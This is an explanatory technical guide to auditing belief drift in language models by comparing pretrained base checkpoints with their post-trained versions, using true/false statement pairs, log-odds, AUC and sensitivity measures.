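# Auditing for belief drift by comparing pretrained and post-trained versions of a language model

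## What the audit asks: did the belief change, or only the report?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of writing to produce a base model, which assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, called the post-trained model. The two versions often answer the same question differently, and an audit for belief drift compares them to find out why. The post-trained model may now treat a claim as more or less likely to be true, or it may treat the claim as before and only report on it differently.

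The sentence "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true, since Bokaro is in India. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions about 1,500 sentences of this form, half of them false, and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". The base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" almost every time, while their post-trained versions told the true sentences from the false ones well. The two base models already had the information they needed, but their answers made little or no use of it. They judged plain sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" almost without error, and a simple classifier could sort the negated sentences correctly using only numbers inside the base models.

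### From a sentence to an answer

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through several dozen layers, which are blocks of computation that each have their own adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer computes a new list for every position in the prompt, called the internal state at that position. Attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write longer text, the software picks a likely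 token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

An auditor can therefore get an answer without letting the model write anything. The prompt ends in "Answer:", and the auditor compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

log-odds = log P("True") − log P("False")

Suppose a base model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The log-odds of "True" over "False" are then about −0.69. If the post-trained model gives 0.55 and 0.40, they are about +0.32. The log-odds also reflect shifts too small to change which word is most likely.

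In this design, information the layers compute about the Bokaro sentence must pass through the positions after it before it can affect the answer. If a classifier can decode from the internal states whether the statement is true, the model has represented its truth. But the readout, the step that turns this information into an answer, can still fail.

### What each stage of training does

In pretraining, the developers feed the model the beginning of a passage, compute the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, they minimize the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This formula has no term for truth, so a sentence from a novel counts as much as a sentence from an atlas, and the model gets better at facts only because they help it predict text. Some developers divide this phase further.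 *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, lists a midtraining stage and an extension to longer texts before post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect pairs of prompts and good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. At this stage they also commonly introduce a chat template, a fixed layout that uses special tokens to mark the start and end of each user and assistant turn. Fine-tuning data can contain examples of the same task that the auditor sets. Laubrock searched the 939,344 fine-tuning conversations of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false.

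Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines in its account of OLMo 2's training, trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer without the second model. Both methods adjust the language model's weights towards the raters' preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear", which is one reason to suspect that a changed answer reflects something other than changed information.

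Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a fixed rule, such as checking that the final number in a math answer is correct. These rules may never test where Bokaro is, but training on one task can still change answers on another because all tasks share the same weights. Developers sometimes save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each of these stages, so an auditor can look for the stage at which an answer changed.

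### Four ways an answer can change

Post-training can change a model's answers by giving it new information. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when their Llama 3 model's pretraining data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that needs a further step, for example: who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and who is that artist's father? They found that a model already trained in multi-step reasoning learned such facts and used them better than the base model did.

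The readout can change while the information stays the same, as it seems to have done for Bokaro.

A model can also become more or less willing to give an answer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared directions in the internal states of base and post-trained models. A direction here is a pattern of numbers that separates one kind of input from another. The direction separating true from false statements was much alike in both models, but the direction separating requests a model refuses from requests it answers differed. Nobody trains a model to refuse questions about Bokaro, but if the sentence placed a city in a disputed territory, a post-trained model might decline or hedge where its base model answered plainly. The auditor would then see a change in the log-odds even though the model's view had not changed.

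Finally, the answer may come from a different character. Pretraining text comes from millions of writers, and a base model continues each text in the style of its writer, so it tends to continue a pupil's error-filled quiz sheet with more errors. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarizes the persona selection model, a proposal by Marks and colleagues that language models continually select the persona that best fits the context. Post-training makes one persona, the helpful assistant, the default. If the base model answered the Bokaro question as a careless test-taker and the post-trained model answered it as an assistant, the two answers came from different characters.

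Several of these changes can happen at once. For the audit, they fall into two groups, belief drift and reporting changes. In belief drift, the post-trained model treats a claim as more or less likely than the base model did, and the difference shows across questions, tasks and internal states. In a reporting change, the model's output about a claim changes, but other answers or internal states still follow the earlier view. New information normally counts as belief drift, and changes of readout or willingness normally count as reporting changes. A change of character can be either, depending on how widely it affects the model's answers and internal states.

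### A definition of belief that an auditor can test

Saying that a model treats a claim as likely attributes a belief to it, and philosophers disagree about what belief is. Dispositionalism suits an audit best. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on this account, believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the belief were true. Someone who believes that Bokaro is in India will say so in a quiz, look for flights to India when planning a trip there, and expect to pay in rupees. Agreement among many different answers is therefore much better evidence of belief than a single answer, which is weak evidence on its own.

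Herrmann and Levinstein would also examine the model's internal states, arguing that these are completely open to inspection and that behavior is too limited a basis for inferring a language model's beliefs. They set four standards that a representation must meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires that the decoded answers are mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires that the representation is logically consistent, so that a high value for "Bokaro is in India" goes with a low one for "Bokaro is not in India", and that it survives rephrasing. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, for cities as for arithmetic. Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text, so altering the representation should change the answers to match.

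No single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing an earlier team's classifiers, which judged truth from a model's internal states with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts. When the test included negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The classifiers had picked up some property that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences. In the Bokaro case, that property could be whether the city and the country belong together.

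For an audit, a model treats a claim as true to the extent that its answers about the claim fit its answers about related claims, that it relies on the claim in reasoning and decisions, and that an internal state carries the information. Accuracy on settled questions shows that the measuring method works. It can't be required of each belief, because then no model could have a false belief and the audit would have no distortion to look for. Uniformity is also mostly a requirement for the method, since a classifier that works only for claims about cities is of little help with other claims.

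The relation between claims was an early concern. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) already asked whether changing one belief of a model also changes the beliefs that it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. The most direct recent test of the behavioral part comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, forecasting social science experiments) and asked for 16 outputs per case, among them probability estimates, bets and yes-or-no decisions. Then they tried to explain all 16 with one number z between 0 and 1, the inferred degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j their statistical model is

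logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The constraint on β means that a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely, and α allows each decision its own threshold. For the most capable models this worked. Probability estimates predicted held-out decisions, and decisions predicted estimates, with between 80 and 95 percent of cases in the right order, where guessing gives 50. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their thresholds moved when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a cost. How well talk of belief fits a model is therefore itself a measurement, and an auditor should expect it to come out differently for different models, perhaps also for two versions of one model.

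### Objections to speaking of belief at all

A base model continues text. It will place Bokaro in India if the text opens like an atlas entry, and in China if the text is the first page of a novel set in a Chinese Bokaro. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) illustrates this with two prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" yields Neil Armstrong, and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to yields the Shire. The first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a story, but in both cases the model supplies the words most likely to follow. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates many characters in superposition. If that is right, the base model has no view that could drift, and the audit compares a simulator of many characters with a single character.

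Shanahan extends his argument from base models to simple question-answering systems. He holds that these systems have no beliefs, properly speaking, because they have no access to a world against which they could check their words, and that fine-tuning does not change this. In his view, they contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that his claim is about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he sees the concept of belief as closely tied to behavior. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a different difficulty. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, they may not be beliefs, because a belief is judged by whether it is true and is defective if it is false. A base model that correctly predicts a false sentence in a novel has made no mistake by the standard of its training.

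Herrmann and Levinstein reply to these arguments that what training rewards does not determine how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A program that predicts text could likewise track truth because doing so improves its predictions, but whether it does is an empirical question.

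The audit only has to establish that each version of the model is disposed to respond in stable, measurable ways under stated conditions, and that these dispositions differ between versions. Even if a model is no more than an encyclopedia, its versions can be compared as two editions can. A base model will readily continue a novel, so the audit needs to fix the conditions by asking both versions the same plain factual question in several wordings. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) provides some evidence that base models respond regularly enough for this. It found that Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored about the same on a question-answering test of accuracy and logical coherence.

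This reply leaves several questions open, including whose dispositions these are. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether a mind would belong to the model, to a single running conversation, or to a persona that recurs across conversations, and accepts that on one of these views simultaneous conversations with the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. The question matters in practice because a model's answers can vary between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. An auditor who takes only one reasoned answer from each version can mistake this variation for drift.

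The reply also doesn't specify how stable a disposition has to be, or how different two versions must be to count as "drift". Herrmann and Levinstein considered how beliefs should stay coherent while training changes the weights, but declined to set a standard. A finding about dispositions does not show that a model is dishonest, since deception requires knowing that what one says is false. Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

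### What each combination of findings means

For each claim, the auditor compares the two versions to check whether the model's representation of the claim as true or false changed, and whether its answer changed.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Represented truth unchanged | No sign of drift on this claim, provided the tests could have detected one | Reporting change: a different readout, a different willingness to answer, or a different character |
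| Represented truth changed | Possible hidden drift: the familiar answer survives, but related questions and decisions may go another way | Candidate for belief drift, including the uptake of new information |

A comparison of answers alone would miss the cases in the lower left cell. A model could keep producing a well-rehearsed sentence about a topic after the internal states on which its other answers depend had changed. The cases in the lower right cell are only candidates for belief change, because a change that shows up in one question and one internal measurement may be shallow. Researchers can test separately how deep an implanted belief goes.

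Bokaro belongs in the upper right cell, though not perfectly. Laubrock found that in OLMo 2 supervised fine-tuning also changed how the middle layers encode the fact that a sentence is negated. "Represented truth" is shorthand for measurements at particular layers and positions, and these need not all agree. Also, by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, information that a model carries but does not use is not yet a belief, so one could argue that the two base models had no belief about the negated sentence and acquired one in post-training. But the same base models handled the affirmative sentences correctly, which supports a reporting change, because they already had Bokaro's location right and went wrong only on the negated question.

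None of the four cells is good or bad in itself. Drift can correct an error, as when a model learns a fact from after its pretraining data ended, or replace a correct view with a wrong one. Reporting changes can also help or hurt. The answers about negated sentences improved, but in the same study post-training made the models worse, on average, at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. One small set of training data can do both. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news articles to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, the answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but fell below chance on chat messages, where the signs that mark news as AI-written instead indicate a human author. The two versions are enough to detect a change, but judging whether it is an improvement requires an answer key or some other standard from outside the models,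 which doesn't exist for many claims that people care about.

### The expectation that only style changes

For some years, many researchers assumed by default that post-training changes only the report. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, human judges found its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43 percent of cases. Adding 30 example dialogues greatly improved its multi-turn conversation, although sets of examples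 this small could hardly have taught it much knowledge.

The judges in that experiment rated how good an answer looked as a whole, which can be far from whether it is right. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent, yet an AI judge preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84 percent of the time. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also reports that restyling a base model's output into numbered steps led it to correct answers more often. An auditor who assumes format is separate from content may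 miss that changing the format can change the answer.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the claim in a measurable form. The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. With the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, programs could reach 67.6 percent on the school mathematics test, compared with 1.1 percent with random weights, but the best score required a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits scored hardly any better. On this account, pretraining makes a good score possible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it, although the post-training data included training problems for this test, which may explain part of the effect.

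This is close to the distinction between represented truth and readout, and it gives an auditor some reason to expect the upper right cell more often than the lower two. That expectation should carry little weight in a particular case, because the experiments behind it measured skills and the quality of whole answers, which would not reveal a few wrong facts among thousands. A thousand examples are more than enough to teach a model one falsehood about Bokaro, even if they are too few to teach it geography.

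## Choosing the checkpoints and the statements to test

An audit attributes every difference between two saved copies of a model to post-training, so post-training should be the only thing that separates them. Release names are a poor guide to which copies meet this condition. In the open model family InternLM2, internlm2-7b looks like the obvious starting point for the chat model, but the developers built the chat model from internlm2-base-7b and gave internlm2-7b additional pretraining. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found the right parent on the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a release, for *Coopshift*, their study of how seven model families cooperate in repeated games. An auditor who compared the chat model with internlm2-7b would mistake the effects of that additional pretraining, which the chat model never received, for effects of post-training.

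### Establishing that one checkpoint descends from the other

Two checkpoints make a valid pair if they share an architecture, the developer's documentation names the first as the starting point of the second, and no further pretraining lies between them. A shared architecture is not enough on its own. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre (*Apertus*, 2025). Versions 1.0 and 1.5 have the same architecture, but *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, beyond the original 15 trillion, before post-training began. The correct baseline for the 1.5 assistant is therefore the 1.5 base model.

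Good documentation gives the starting weights and the data for every training stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives both for the smallest OLMo 2 model. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the end of mid-training, preference optimization starts from the final fine-tuned model, and an identifier specifies the exact version of each dataset. Developers can replace a model's files without changing its name, so an auditor should record which version they downloaded. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a snapshot hash for each of its checkpoints, which identifies the exact state of the files. Where documentation is missing, the auditor can compare the weights directly. This rough check can show that the supposed parent model is unrelated, but it may miss a short stretch of extra pretraining.

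The software used to run the models can also create a difference between them. When Xu and colleagues converted their checkpoints to another file format for evaluation, the conversion dropped a setting that controls how the model encodes word positions. This error lowered the converted models' scores and accounted for part of an apparent decline in ability. Before testing any beliefs, an auditor should run both versions in the same software and reproduce a published score for each.

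### Base models that have already trained on instructions

Even the correct base model may have trained on the kind of material that developers use in post-training. OLMo 3's mid-training, for example, was a final stretch of 100 billion tokens chosen for quality. According to *Olmo 3*, 5 percent of these tokens came from Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and 1.1 percent came from the Tülu 3 conversations, a public fine-tuning collection. About 8 percent more was worked-out reasoning, much of it written by other models. In a trial run, this material raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. The developers did, however, remove the chat template's special tokens. A trial model trained with those tokens kept printing them, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49 percent to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer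 find its answers.

Apertus 1.5 was trained on less of this data, about 3 billion tokens in instruction format near the end of pretraining, including some of its own fine-tuning data. Other contamination is accidental. *Position* (2025) acknowledges that instruction data often ends up in pretraining text, intentionally or not, and people have posted many chatbot transcripts on the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, but says nobody can rule out that later ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' output.

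A contaminated base model makes post-training look less influential than it is. If mid-training on instructions already changed the model's belief in a claim, the base and post-trained versions will agree about it, and the auditor will conclude that the belief didn't change. The base model may also adopt the assistant's character without being prompted to, which hides a change of character.

The negated sentences about cities show how hard it is to prove this in a particular case. The OLMo 2 base model judged them badly, while the OLMo 3 base model judged them perfectly. The Tülu 3 conversations in OLMo 3's mid-training could explain the difference, since they include many true-or-false questions, but OLMo 3 may also have had better pretraining data. The Apertus 1.5 base model had also trained on instructions, yet it ranked the true negated sentences below the false ones. Flan can't explain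 the difference between the OLMo models, because OLMo 2's mid-training included the same selection from it.

The practical remedy is to add a third checkpoint, from the end of the main pretraining stage and before mid-training. Both OLMo generations include one. Comparing it with the official base model can reveal changes that the usual two-way comparison would miss. These changes may not have been caused by the instructions in the mid-training data, because that data also contains new web pages, code and mathematics.

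### Attributing a change to a stage

Checkpoints from between the base model and the finished assistant narrow the search further. Three model families offer them for every main stage:

| Model | Published checkpoints, in order of training |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | base, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B | one base with three lines: "Instruct" and "Think" each go through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning; "RL-Zero" goes straight to reinforcement learning |
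| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference optimization, alignment with a published charter of values |

Laubrock used these checkpoints to find when the models improved on negated sentences. He measured sensitivity, which is 0 when the graded answers do not separate true from false sentences and negative when they rank false sentences above true ones. Sensitivity rose with supervised fine-tuning in both OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, and the later stages did not raise it further. In OLMo 2 it rose from 0.80 to 3.36 and ended at 3.10. In Apertus 1.5 it rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed, and stayed there.

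Opinions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion and found that supervised fine-tuning set them, while three methods of preference optimization barely changed them afterwards. An auditor should still test the later checkpoints. When Laubrock asked OLMo 3 Instruct whether short chat messages came from a person or an AI, sensitivity dropped only at the preference stage, from −0.09 to −0.30.

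A sequence of checkpoints shows when a belief changed but doesn't fully explain why. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so its effect may depend on the earlier training. Preference optimization might change a model's belief in a claim only because fine-tuning had already made that belief less firm. The study therefore trained models along five paths, including fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning followed by the two later stages in either order. Few auditors can afford that, but the RL-Zero line of OLMo 3 is a free, partial substitute. If the belief changes there too, supervised fine-tuning was not necessary for the change.

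### Models without a published base version

Outsiders can't run this comparison on the leading closed models because the developers have not published the base versions. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues described the most capable language models as accessible only through proprietary interfaces. In the pilot for a November 2026 study, Laubrock put authorship questions to four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but all six base models in the main experiments came from families with downloadable weights.

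Outsiders can still test a closed assistant on the same claims in many wordings, check whether its decisions fit its stated views, and repeat the test when a new version appears. They can't attribute a difference between two releases to post-training, since the developer may have changed the pretraining as well. They also can't compare internal states or find which training stage caused a change. The developer could do all of this, or let an outside auditor do it under supervision.

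Even some open-weight models have no released base version. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of each of its models except Phi-4, whose developers had withheld the base version over safety concerns. *Olmo 3* notes that the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 lacks a released base version, although the 8-billion-weight model has one.

Rebuilding the missing base model from the assistant does not seem to work. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2 and first-generation OLMo models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback and trained them further on ordinary text. The models still predicted text worse than their base models did after the same extra training. The experiment measured prediction rather than beliefs, but it gives no reason to trust a reconstructed base model.

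### Building the statement set

Each test item is a pair of sentences, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. Laubrock used 748 such pairs about cities. Du and colleagues also gave both sentences the same number of tokens and varied only the subject, as in "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Equal length matters later, when the auditor swaps internal states between the sentences position by position. Because the rest of each pair is identical, a general bias toward the word "True", or toward sentences about cities, affects both sentences equally.

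Plain pairs have a weakness, which the negated versions expose:

| Sentence | True? | Do city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | yes | yes |
| Bokaro is in China | no | no |
| Bokaro is not in China | yes | no |
| Bokaro is not in India | no | yes |

A model that only checks whether the two names belong together gets the first two sentences right and the last two wrong. Testing all four sentences lets the auditor tell whether post-training changed where the model places Bokaro or how it handles "not".

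Next, the auditor should choose facts that the post-training data are likely to cover. The fine-tuning data of Apertus 1.5 contain about 269,000 medical examples, 7 percent of the text conversations, so medical claims are good candidates for that model. Du and colleagues extracted 55 pairs of statements from facts in the Tülu 3 conversations. The auditor should also note which answer appears in the training data for each claim, right or wrong, because this predicts the direction of any drift.

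Control facts are ones with no evident connection to post-training, such as the locations of small towns whose names never occur in the fine-tuning data. They should have the same sentence form and difficulty as the facts related to it. If both groups shift equally, the likely cause is a general change, such as a new way of answering true-or-false questions. If only the related facts shift, the most likely cause is the content of the training data.

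Matching statements on difficulty can itself produce a false finding. Answers vary somewhat with the wording, so the statements that the base model got right on one occasion include some it got right by luck, and the post-trained model will seem to have forgotten these. To avoid this, the auditor can select statements with one wording and test them with another. The set should also leave room for accuracy to rise or fall. Every OLMo 2 and Apertus checkpoint judged Laubrock's plain city sentences almost perfectly, so these could have revealed a loss of accuracy but hardly a gain.

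Testing recent facts shows whether post-training supplied new information. These facts must postdate everything in the base model's training data, which can run later than expected. One of the web collections in OLMo 3's mid-training continued until June 3, 2025. Post-training can also supply new facts indirectly. Apertus 1.5 learned partly from reasoning written by newer models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B, whose training data may have covered events that Apertus 1.5's pretraining data did not. Dating each event is therefore better than relying on one official cutoff. A few events from after both versions' training are a useful extra check, since any shift in answers about them comes from guessing.

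All of these statements need a settled answer. Claims without an answer key call for a different design.

### Searching the fine-tuning data for the judgment

Before interpreting a change, an auditor should search the fine-tuning data for requests like the ones in the test. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's data, the Tülu 3 mixture, using text patterns for typical phrasings. He searched a random tenth of the 3.7 million conversations in Apertus 1.5's data the same way, then read the matches to see which were genuine.

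The 2,685 true-or-false requests in Tülu 3 make up about three in every thousand conversations and mostly concern factual claims. Apertus contains an estimated 2,300, mostly mathematical statements with written-out reasoning, often including negations. Neither search found a request to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The patterns for such requests matched five conversations in Tülu 3, but all were false alarms, including one about a training script for an audio classifier.

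This fits the opposite effects that post-training had on the two judgments but doesn't establish the cause, so Laubrock went on to change the training data himself. His authorship questions were in German, but only 992 of the Tülu 3 conversations were, so finding no such requests among them is weak evidence. For Apertus, the search found nothing in a random tenth of the data, so the full mixture is unlikely to contain more than about 30 such requests, but only if the search patterns catch every phrasing. An auditor can estimate how many requests the patterns miss by adding some with varied wordings to the data and counting how many the search finds.

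Auditors also need to read the matches. When Xu and colleagues looked for test questions that had leaked into one multilingual dataset, their software flagged 9,114 examples, and a manual check of 100 suggested that about 71 percent were genuine. They also found that 97.6 percent of the yes-or-no answers in one set of satellite-image questions were "yes". Training on such data may make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general, which an auditor could mistake for a change of view on many separate claims. The search should therefore cover the names in the test statements, the form of the question and the balance of the answers, and include the preference and mid-training data.

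### How many pairs, and how many models

The two sentences in a pair are not independent observations, because a model that has learned nothing about Bokaro can do no better than chance on either. Laubrock therefore used a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs. A program draws 748 pairs at random from the 748, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two versions of the model on that draw. It does this a thousand times or more, and the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. Drawing single sentences would break up the pairs and give a range that is too narrow or too wide. If the set also has negated sentences, all four sentences about a city should stay together.

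To estimate how many pairs an audit needs, suppose the auditor records for each pair whether the model gives the true sentence higher log-odds of "True" than the false one. Suppose also that after post-training 10 percent of pairs go from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 percentage points. Scoring each pair's change as −1, 0 or +1, the standard deviation is

s = √(0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.384

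and the number of pairs that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.384 / 0.05)² ≈ 460.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, which is larger than the loss itself. With 748 pairs, it would be under 3 points. If the same share of pairs switched, detecting a loss half as large would take about four times as many pairs as detecting the full loss, or close to 1,900. By the same calculation, the 55 pairs that Du and colleagues drew from Tülu 3 were enough to compare internal states, but too few to reliably detect a change in the answers unless it was about 15 points or more.

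Small subsets can mislead in practice too. The OLMo 2 base model's sensitivity on negated sentences was 0.80 with all 748 pairs, 0.63 with 300 and 0.34 with 100. The smallest subset was the first 100 pairs on the list. An auditor who can't test every pair should draw pairs at random instead.

More pairs make a finding about one model more precise, but showing that post-training affects models in general depends on the number of separate model families. Liu and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints and counted them as seven estimates, one per family. Laubrock had 18 comparisons of authorship judgments, from six families and three collections of texts, and based his main test on the six family averages. The average change in sensitivity was −0.34, with a 95 percent interval from −0.56 to −0.11 and a p-value of .012. An analysis that came closer to treating the 18 comparisons as independent gave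 a p-value of .003, which he considers too optimistic. Even six may overstate the number of independent families, because two are sizes of Gemma 3 and two are generations of OLMo with some shared training data.

An auditor who tests five groups of statements at three stages makes 15 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54 percent, so each test needs a stricter threshold, which requires more pairs. These numbers all apply to the average over a group of claims. If post-training changed only the model's belief about Bokaro, 460 pairs about other cities would not reveal it. To test a single claim, the auditor needs many wordings of that claim and many questions whose answers depend on it.

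## Comparing the answers of the two versions

Once the auditor has a matched pair of checkpoints and a balanced set of statements, they ask both versions the same questions. The wording of the prompt and the order of the options need care, because either can shift a model's answers nearly as much as post-training does.

### How to ask

The procedure that Laubrock used to compare his six base models, which have 4 to 12 billion weights each, with their post-trained versions suits any audit of statements that are either true or false:

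1. Write one plain prompt and give exactly the same text to both versions. For Bokaro it could read: "Is the following statement true or false? Statement: The city of Bokaro is not in China. Answer with one word (True or False). Answer:". Leave out the chat template, since base models have usually not learned to use one.
2. Take the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word and compute the log-odds. Tokenizers often treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token, so add up both spellings.
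3. Swap the options ("False or True"), ask again and average the two log-odds.
4. Add the probabilities of the two answer words. If the sum is below 30 percent in either version, leave the comparison out of the statistical tests.
5. Repeat all of this with at least two other wordings, such as a paraphrase and a prompt that puts the question in a different place.
6. Ask the post-trained version again inside its chat template, and report these answers as a separate condition. If the template opens a section for written-out reasoning, close that section empty, so that the next word is still the answer.

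The 30 percent cutoff in step 4 is a convention. Laubrock tried keeping only comparisons in which both versions put at least half of their probability on the answer words. This removed half of his data but hardly changed the average result.

### Telling ignorance from a lean

The simplest way to summarize the log-odds is accuracy: count every value above zero as "True" and work out the share of correct answers. But a model can score 50 percent on a balanced set for two very different reasons, as these invented log-odds show:

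| Statement | True? | Leaning model | Ignorant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is not in China | yes | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Seattle is not in France | yes | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Bokaro is not in India | no | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| Seattle is not in the United States | no | −2.1 | −2.0 |

Both models answer "False" to all four statements, so each gets two right. But the leaning model gives both true statements higher values than either false one, so it can tell them apart. The ignorant model's values are unrelated to whether the statements are true.

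The area under the curve, or AUC, measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement has higher log-odds of "True" than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 1 for the leaning model and 0.5 for the ignorant model, because the ignorant model gives the true statement higher log-odds in two of the four possible pairings. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank false statements above true ones.

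Sensitivity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

d' = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. If the log-odds of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, d' is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The factor √2 is needed because the AUC depends on the difference between two random draws, which varies √2 times as much as a single draw. A d' of 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, and −0.88 to about 0.27. A perfect AUC would make d' infinite, so Laubrock capped it according to the number of statements. For 748 pairs, the cap is 4.54.

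The criterion measures the lean:

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and F is the share of false statements that it calls true. A positive c means the model leans towards answering "False". A small correction keeps both shares away from 0 and 1, where z is infinite.

On the negated statements, the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models lean towards "False", with a c of 2.6 and 3.0 respectively. A c of 2.6 corresponds to calling only about one statement in 200 true. Both models are right about half the time, so accuracy alone would suggest that they are equally unable to tell true statements from false ones. But OLMo 2's d' of 0.80 shows that it weakly tended to rank true statements above false ones, while Apertus's d' of −0.88 shows that it tended to rank them below. A lean can't produce a negative d', because adding the same amount to all log-odds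 doesn't change their order.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an even stronger lean towards one answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises, which it did in half of them. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent, but its log-odds separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Replacing the threshold between the two answers with one fitted on other problems raised accuracy to 81 percent. The base version already leaned strongly towards "YES", so post-training had not created the lean.

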